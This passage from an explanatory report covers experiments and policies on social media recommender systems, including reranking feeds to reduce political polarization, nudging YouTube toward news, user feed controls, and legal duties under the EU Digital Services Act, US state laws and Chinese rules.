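The changes in anger and sadness no longer showed up in the survey after the experiment. The change in warmth did, but only a day had passed. These effects are unlikely to have come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

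The result seems to conflict with the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, where greatly reducing posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on affective polarization. Walter Quattrociocchi, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, suggests that changing the ideology of what people see often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. That is plausible because most of the like-minded posts on Facebook probably weren't political. The two experiments also differed in platform, year and length. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo points out on the same page that the X experiment covered only people who used the website during a heated campaign and were willing to install the extension.

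Political posts as a whole got more engagement than other posts, but hostile posts got no more than moderate political ones. A ranking that rewards engagement could therefore make a feed more hostile just by promoting politics. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in 2025. It did find that people with the less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

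### How bridging-based ranking scores a post

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides of a divide are likely to value. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested two ways of scoring them. Under the rule called Diverse Approval, a language model rates each post about politics or social issues from 1 to 5, first for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat would find it, then for an average Republican. The lower of the two ratings is the post's bridging score, and a post needs at least 3 to qualify. Here are three invented posts:

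| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Republican senator | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Guide to a new tax credit | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Report on a hospital closing | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

Ranking by the lower of the two sides' ratings puts the attack behind the tax guide, because one side's enthusiasm can't make up for the other side's dislike. Ranking by the average would put the attack ahead.

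The second method judges a post's language. Classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, estimate how far a post or comment shows constructive features such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One version ranks by the average of these. Another subtracts penalties:

score = constructive features − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The penalties cover features such as insults, moral outrage and alienation.

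The two methods can give different results. A courteous essay in favour of abortion rights might score well for its language but badly for its predicted appeal to Republicans. Both methods also rely on software predictions about people, and Stray and colleagues did not systematically check their language model's ratings against the opinions of real Democrats and Republicans. Community Notes, the system X uses to add context to misleading posts, applies the same principle to ratings from real users who usually disagree.

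### Five ranking rules on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested these methods in the largest independent trial of alternative rankings so far. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 US users, including 2,729 in a control group. As in the experiment on X, a browser extension altered the feeds, this time on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. A panel of judges chose three of the ranking rules from competition entries. The organisers chose the two that use Jigsaw's classifiers, and Jigsaw partly funded the tests of those two.

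| Rule | What it does | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves constructive posts and comments up | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves insults and outrage down | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy expectations of either party | No significant change |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones both parties should value | No significant change |
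| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 SD |

With all five rules combined, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the sample to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmth towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1-degree change on X, but that was a change only in warmth towards the other party.

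An effect this small doesn't contradict the null results from Facebook in 2020, since Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more. The effect could also be partly due to chance. The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes, and even if the rules had done nothing, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. The estimates for all five rules were in the same direction, which is reassuring, but less so because the rules shared a control group. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

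General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but there was no detectable change in empathy with the other party, support for political violence or well-being. Knowledge of the news didn't detectably change either, even under the rule that added news. Nearly everyone had had an altered feed for at least two months by the last survey, so the effect is unlikely to be a passing reaction to something new. But the feeds were still altered then, so the survey couldn't show whether the effect would outlast them.

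Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, although Diverse Approval reduced time on X. The increase on X is evidence that a platform's existing ranking doesn't necessarily maximise even the time people spend.

People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD on an index covering things like meaningful connections and content that is bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News worsened experiences the most, though it also reduced polarization about as much as any other rule. News can be depressing, and both rules added posts from unfamiliar accounts to the feed, sometimes in place of posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

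### Playing news in the background

Software on users' own computers can also change what a recommender learns. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024), 2,142 frequent YouTube users agreed to install a browser extension. For some of them, the extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes during the second and third weeks. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. YouTube counted these as views and adjusted its recommendations. The table gives the share of news for this group, from an analysis of the 1,188 participants who had used YouTube enough to be included.

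| | Week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 | Week 4, after the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recommended videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Share of watched videos | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

Changing what YouTube offered increased news viewing, which hardly changed in the control group and didn't detectably change among people who instead saw a banner about the benefits of following the news. The average slant of recommended political and news videos also moved towards the centre, roughly as expected from adding a balanced set of videos to a one-sided history.

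A survey at the end of the third week found no effect on political participation, the accuracy of beliefs, affective polarization or support for democratic norms. Interest in news doesn't seem to have grown much either. In the fourth week YouTube recommended more news than ever, but people watched less than half as much of it as before. The drop also means the number of recommendations can't fully explain the earlier rise in viewing.

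Yu and colleagues used the daily records to estimate the loop in both directions. When the share of news among recommended videos rose by one percentage point, the share among watched videos rose by 0.16 points. When the share watched rose by one point, the share recommended rose by only 0.02 points. Multiplying the two gives a very weak loop, which returns about 0.3% of the original change, far less than the tenth in the example with dieting videos. The estimate compares one day with the next, so it would miss changes that build up over months, and it does not measure what users think. Still, it is one of the few attempts to measure both directions in the same people.

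### Slower updates and added variety

Demotion and background videos change what goes into the recommender or comes out of it. A platform could also change how quickly the recommender learns. In simulations, Kalimeris and colleagues reduced the size of each correction to the user's profile as time passed. Under one schedule, the 200th correction is a tenth of full size, and the first 200 add up to about 59 full-sized corrections. The simulated recommender kept showing a wider range of items, and the user's preferences grew more slowly.

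Preferences change more slowly in the model because of its assumption that a user's tastes stay only slightly ahead of the profile. Real people's tastes may keep changing while their profiles stay the same. Slower learning also harms people whose profiles are wrong. If Ruth has always loved running, a slower-learning system will take much longer to detect it, and if she loses interest, it will keep showing her marathons. Kalimeris and colleagues did not test the idea on Facebook, where they considered it infeasible to change the live system's parameters.

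Platforms can also require variety, for example by limiting how many items in a list come from one category. Exploration has a similar effect, and in theory it slows drift most reliably when the pool of items keeps growing. Some evidence suggests that readers accept variety. In a news-site trial described in *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020), re-ranking articles to make recommendations more "dynamic", one of the editors' aims, also made people's reading more dynamic without making the recommendations less accurate, though the trial measured only short-term behaviour. Quotas don't always preserve variety, since the range of products that Beidian's users saw shrank despite one.

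Adding variety may also fail because creators respond to it. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard methods of adding variety did not prevent polarization in a model by Lin and co-authors (2024), in which creators and users influence each other through the recommender. If creators drift towards the audiences they already have, the pool of content can split into two camps. A varied list drawn from that pool would then offer content from both camps and very little in between.

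### Recommending from the user's network

Schüepp and colleagues propose a recommender that uses the social network to decide how much variety to offer. It averages the opinions of the user and everyone who can influence them within a set number of steps. One step covers the accounts the user follows, and two steps also covers the accounts that those accounts follow. The recommender then offers the five creators whose opinions are closest to that average, and the user tends to pick the one closest to their own opinion.

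Suppose Ruth's opinion on some issue is 0.8 and she follows four people with opinions of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. An ordinary recommender would look for creators with opinions near 0.8, while this one, with a range of one step, would look for creators near 0.4.

The researchers simulated 600 users and 50 creators who adapt to their audiences. With a range of zero, which is ordinary personalisation, users gathered in separate clusters around creators. A range of six steps mostly broke up the clusters but showed users content far from their opinions. A range of three steps removed most of the clustering and reduced satisfaction only slightly. It also reduced clustering in a simulation that used a real network of 4,039 Facebook users but gave them invented opinions.

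The best range probably depends on the size of the network. Someone with 200 contacts, each of whom has 200 others, could reach 8 million people in three steps if the circles didn't overlap. On a large platform, the average over three steps would then be nearly the same for everybody, so the recommender would show everyone nearly the same moderate feed. The model also equates satisfaction with agreement, which leaves out users who enjoy an argument, and it assumes that people always move towards what they see.

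### Suggesting people from other groups

The simplest reform of friend suggestion is to reserve some of the suggestions for people in other groups. Among the runners and cyclists, two-thirds of existing ties were within a group, and users accepted people from their own group three times as readily as others. If p is the share of suggestions that come from the user's own group, then

same-group share of new ties = 3p / (3p + 1 − p)

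If the platform reserved two in ten suggestions for the other group (p = 0.8), 92% of new ties would still be within groups. To keep that share at two-thirds, six in ten suggestions would have to come from the other group. If users were equally likely to accept people from either group, about three in ten would be enough. The number needed therefore depends largely on whether the platform can find people whom users will accept, perhaps through a mutual friend or a shared hobby. Ruth, for example, might ignore a random cyclist but follow one who posts good recipes.

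In simulations by Santos and colleagues, connecting people who had few friends in common moderated opinions. Schüepp and colleagues list several other models in which a planner adds or changes ties to reduce polarization. Some of these models also try to limit disagreement between connected people, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose two unconnected people have initial opinions of 1 and −1 and, once connected, each settles halfway between their own initial opinion and the other's current one. Connecting them moves their opinions to ⅓ and −⅓, which are much closer together, but each now has a friend who disagrees with them.

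Critics object that such contact can harden people's views. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that contact with opponents helps or that it backfires. Piccardi and colleagues cite two large field experiments that increased exposure to the other party. One reduced polarization and the other increased it. In an experiment by Levy (2021), which Stray and colleagues describe, people subscribed to news outlets from the other side, and the gap in warmth between the parties narrowed by about one degree.

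The content of the opponents' posts may explain some of the difference. The experiment on X suggests that hostile posts do harm, and a suggestion rule based only on group membership could easily introduce Ruth to a hostile cyclist. Challenging Stereotypes tried to avoid this problem with "surprising validators", trusted people on the reader's own side who support an idea from the other side. On its own, this rule had no significant effect on polarization, and users reported worse experiences. An experiment like LinkedIn's, with opinion surveys added, would be the natural test of cross-group suggestions.

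### Costs to users, creators and platforms

How much a change reduces relevance depends partly on how strictly the platform applies it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, distinguish between meeting a goal at every recommendation and meeting it over a longer period. A rule that three items in every ten must be about something new makes the platform show them to Ruth even when she has two minutes on a bus, while a rule that 30% of what she sees in a week must be new lets it wait until she has more time to browse. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that such goals may eventually make up for the lost relevance by keeping users satisfied and stopping smaller creators from leaving. A test lasting a few weeks would measure the lost relevance but miss most of that benefit.

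Creators' reactions are harder to predict, because these field experiments changed only the participants' feeds and creators had no reason to notice. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, since journalists, politicians and other creators would have an incentive to post more constructively. They would also have an incentive to post whatever the classifier mistakes for constructive. The researchers had to drop a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly responded to comment length, and using it across a whole platform would have led people to write longer comments.

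Someone also has to decide what counts as good variety. Challenging Stereotypes filtered out strongly partisan posts and posts that a language model judged too pessimistic. The second filter could exclude a well-founded warning. Yu and colleagues used a ratings company's scores to select 39 reliable and politically balanced outlets. They say they assume that citizens should watch some news, and they compare a feed that follows users' wishes to serving ice cream for breakfast because people want it.

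People who ask for ice cream may also say they want to eat better, and a platform could let users choose their own settings. But the comparison with food understates the problem, because nutritionists broadly agree that soup is healthier than cake, while the best mix of agreeable, neutral and opposing views is an open normative question, according to *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022). The paper's own remedy also played videos in the background. It aimed for ideological balance and worked less well for right-leaning users, so a platform that adopted it would have to decide whether to intervene more strongly for them than for everyone else.

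## User controls and legal duties

A platform can let users decide how much variety they need instead of deciding for them. User controls let the recommender learn from what people ask for as well as from what they do. By late 2026, the large platforms offered many such controls, and laws in several places required some of them.

### Topic lists, requests and resets

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users a list of topics it has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove topics. According to *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026), Instagram first tested the tool on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes one algorithm that applies across these parts of the app, so a user who removes a topic such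 as running in one place should see less of it in the others.

Facebook followed in October 2026 with a version that accepts requests in the user's own words. A language model interprets the request and may ask follow-up questions. According to Meta's announcement, quoted in The American Bazaar's *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (2026), the feed then changes within the same session. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and states what they want. They can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed (Meta, 2026). Friends who repost the same requests could therefore end up with similar feeds without having watched similar things.

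Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists many simpler settings. Users can mark a recommended post "Not interested", hide posts that contain chosen words, limit political recommendations or switch to a chronological feed. TikTok has keyword filters and topic settings, but Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that the topic settings don't remove a subject entirely.

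These controls differ in how long they last.

| Control | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| "Dear Algo" request on Threads | More or fewer posts on a subject | Three days |
| "Snooze" on Meta's platforms | Pauses suggested posts in the feed | 30 days |
| Interest added on Facebook | Extra weight for that topic | A limited period |
| Reset on Instagram | Recommendations start afresh | Until new behaviour personalises them again |

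The third row comes from Hutchinson (2026), *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. A reset clears what the software has inferred but keeps followed accounts unless the user chooses to unfollow them, so connections that earlier recommendations helped to form can remain.

### When a wish and a habit conflict

Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals. Likes and other interactions supply billions of examples, whereas people seldom press a feedback button. When Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" in 2022, its engineers had to train a model to predict preferences from far fewer data points and then fit it into a system that already used thousands of signals, according to Meta (2022). Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed* reported that "Show more" temporarily raised the ranking score of a post and others like it, while "Show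 less" temporarily lowered the score of that post. Facebook has since renamed the buttons "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022).

Meta uses predictions based on its surveys of Reels viewers in a similar way when it ranks videos. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), a high prediction modestly boosts a video and a low one demotes it.

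Suppose Ruth, whose running number had reached 0.8 by the end of her week, asks for less running. The marathon diary tops her list with a score of 0.76. The software could subtract 0.3 from the score of every running video for three days. The diary would drop to 0.46, below the kitchen sketch at 0.53, and return to the top on the fourth day. The software could instead cut her running number to 0.4, which would lower the diary's score to 0.40, but only for as long as her viewing kept the number down. Three running videos raised her number by 0.4 on that first Monday, so three more could undo her request. She might easily watch three, because she still follows the running coach. The software could also block recommended running videos until she lifts the block, whatever she watches in the meantime.

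Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues for something like the third option when a user explicitly removes or pauses a topic. Someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results may want to remove the topic once the results are reassuring. Reading one related article later shouldn't cancel that request. Trattner would let softer "show less" requests keep adapting to behaviour, provided the platform explains what they mean.

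Behaviour should arguably count, since people forget old settings and change their minds again. A strict block also depends on the software recognising the topic. When a reporter added "snowboarding" to Instagram's list, the first Reel was labelled as snowboarding but showed freestyle skiing, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. Such a mistake is harmless when a user asks for more of a topic, but in a block it would hide videos the user wanted or let unwanted ones through.

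Giving users what they ask for doesn't necessarily weaken the feedback loop either. The topic list starts from past activity, so people who use it may be confirming interests that the feed may have helped to create. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, a feed built from the tweets people said they wanted contained less content from the other political side than the engagement-ranked feed did.

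### How well the buttons work

The largest test of rejection buttons, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), took place on YouTube. The Mozilla Foundation recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four signals or none, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. The researchers then compared how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones in each group.

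| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, a 2024 audit by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, found much better results for the "Not interested" button. Automated accounts watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Pressing the button repeatedly removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, on average, and worked better than any other method tested.

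The two studies measured different things. Mozilla looked for videos similar to the ones people had rejected, while the audit counted every video on an assigned topic. Users' behaviour probably matters too. An automated account that presses the button repeatedly and no longer chooses the topic gives YouTube consistent evidence, whereas a real person may reject one video and watch a similar one the next day. If so, the button works well for people who already avoid the kind of video they reject, but poorly for those who still watch it and need the button most.

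In a survey of 300 US adults that accompanied the audit, 44% did not know the button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or a little under half of the whole sample.

Building a feed from scratch gives people more control but takes more work. Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* (2026) reports on Bonsai, a research system that lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary language and then adjust where posts come from and how the system filters and ranks them. In a trial lasting several days, 15 Bluesky users found new content and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. Because the participants were few and all willing to try an experimental tool, the trial can show that such feeds are usable but not how many people would bother to make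 one.

People's general preferences also differ from their habits. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest social media users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Perhaps people who enjoy ranked feeds spend more time on social media, or perhaps long use has accustomed them to ranking. A single survey can't separate these explanations. People who state a preference also won't necessarily change a setting, and most participants in the experiment on X had been using the default feed.

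### Users who ration their clicks

Users can also limit a recommender's influence without any settings, by ignoring some of what it offers. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* works out when this would succeed. After a click, the user's opinion changes as in the anchored model by Rossi and colleagues, with weights of α on the initial opinion, β on the current opinion and the rest on the recommendation. After a skipped recommendation, only the first two count:

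next opinion = (α × initial opinion + β × current opinion)/(α + β)

Suppose that α and β are both 0.3 and that a user who starts at −1, firmly against some proposal, keeps receiving articles at +1. If she clicks on all of them, her opinion settles at about 0.14, slightly in favour. Each article she then skips halves the gap between her current opinion and her original one. Three skips in a row would take her opinion back to about −0.86.

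The more moderate of the model's two strategies divides time into blocks of, say, ten articles. The user clicks on the first several articles in each block and skips the rest. If her opinion at the end of a block is further from its starting point than she will tolerate, she clicks on fewer in the next. If she tolerates a shift of 0.3 and drops one click each time she exceeds it, she settles at eight clicks out of ten.

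This defence seems to require little effort, but the model's guarantee covers only her opinion at the end of each block, when she checks it. In this example, her opinion still rises to about 0.14 while she is clicking, then falls back during the two skips.

The quick recovery follows from the model's assumption that α is at least as large as β, which means every skipped recommendation removes at least half of any drift. On X, by contrast, switching off the ranked feed did not detectably change people's views. The user must also remember what she originally thought and notice that her opinion has changed, which is hardest when drift is slow. The paper that presents the model cites surveys in which people reported making strategic choices about what to engage with, so the behaviour is realistic, but it may not restore their earlier opinions.

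### Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some controls compulsory. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users directly access and change that setting. Article 38 applies only to "very large" platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to predict things like a person's interests). As Trattner notes, neither article creates a general right to a full reset.

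Under Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess at least once a year how their services, including their recommenders, contribute to systemic risks such as harm to minors, public debate and mental well-being. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Article 40 requires the same platforms to give researchers data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for internal as well as public data. The internal data could include records of what users saw, which outsiders have mostly lacked.

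For minors, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines go further than the articles on recommenders. The guidelines advise platforms to give more weight to what young users say they want than to what their behaviour suggests. They also recommend letting young users reset their recommendations completely and permanently, and ensuring that their feedback has lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether a platform meets its duty to protect minors.

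Users have little control over their feed if a platform keeps undoing their choice. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram had been switching users back to the feed based on profiling after those users had chosen another one. The court ordered Meta to make the alternative feed easier for Dutch users to reach and to keep it in place once they chose it.

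The Commission's own cases have dealt more directly with the design of recommenders. In 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok and Meta that covered, among other things, possible rabbit-hole effects. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, naming endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case for the company to answer and doesn't establish a breach. In January 2026 the Commission also extended an investigation of X to its recommender, including the planned switch to one based on Grok, the AI model developed by X's sister company.

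The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In October, it had announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok also made such data too difficult to obtain.

### Minors' feeds in the United States and the off switch in China

California and New York both passed laws in 2024 against "addictive feeds" for minors. Broadly, without a parent's consent, a platform may not use information about someone under 18 or their device to choose or order the posts they see. It may still show posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow. Until January 2027, California's law covers only users whom a platform knows to be minors. From then on, platforms must take reasonable steps to establish users' ages. New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the state's restrictions start 180 days after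 the rules are final.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law as a restriction on free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the rule on feeds. A personalised feed counts as protected speech if it expresses the platform's own views, which depends on how the feed works. The court found that NetChoice had not shown enough to defeat the rule for feeds in general, but individual companies could still contest the law as it applied to them. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. In September 2024, a federal judge in Utah had blocked a law that would have made platforms turn off autoplay and endless scrolling for minors. Rules on how a feed looks are not necessarily safer in court than rules on how it selects posts.

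China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect in March 2022 and cover adults too. Article 17 requires services to offer either an option that doesn't target users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. Services must also let users choose or delete the tags used to target them. Other articles forbid recommenders that induce addiction, and encourage services to break up runs of similar content. In November 2024 the authorities began a campaign whose targets included "information cocoons", a Chinese term close to "filter bubble".

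| Place | Who can get a feed without profiling | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Any user of a very large platform | The platform may keep its profiled feed |
| California and New York | Minors | The minor's feed isn't personalised |
| China | Any user of a covered service | The service may keep its personalised feed |

The Chinese rules also require services to promote "mainstream values", including on home pages and lists of trending topics. If users switch off personalisation, their own clicks no longer drive the feed, but official priorities still shape it.

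### Where each duty would act on the loop

The EU and China let users opt out, which most may never do, whereas the two US states change the default. The difference can be illustrated with the invented dieting figures, in which a ranked feed left average interest 0.3 points higher than a chronological one. If the ranked feed is the default and one user in twenty leaves it, the average falls by 0.015. If the chronological feed is the default and half of users return to ranking, it falls by 0.15, ten times as much. Both results assume that users who switch respond like everyone else. But those who switch may be people who already worry about their feeds, and they may be either the most affected by them or the least in need of the option.

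The effect of opting out also depends on timing. Accounts that people followed while using X's ranked feed stayed in their feeds after they switched to chronological order, so someone who opts out after years of personalisation keeps part of its effect. A 13-year-old who opens a first account under the California rule would start without that history, unlike an older teenager who already has an account.

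Friend suggestions could let the effects of past behaviour build up even in an unpersonalised feed. The state laws define an addictive feed by how it selects media, so a list of suggested accounts may fall outside that definition. A minor could accept suggestions based on past behaviour and then see those accounts' posts in the feed. The DSA's definition of a recommender is broader and arguably covers suggested accounts. If so, Article 38 would require a version that doesn't rely on profiling. A list of the most popular accounts would qualify, but it might send everyone to the same few accounts.

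China's right to delete tags corresponds to setting the platform's estimate of Ruth's interest in running to zero. Unless the service also stops inferring the tag, her next few running videos could restore it. Explaining the ranking affects the loop only if a user acts on the explanation.

The DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks can affect users who never change their settings, because it can oblige a platform to change the default ranking. It is also the hardest duty to enforce, because the Commission has to show that a recommender contributes to a risk and that the platform's response was inadequate. Article 40 could help by giving researchers platform data, which they could combine with repeated surveys of users.
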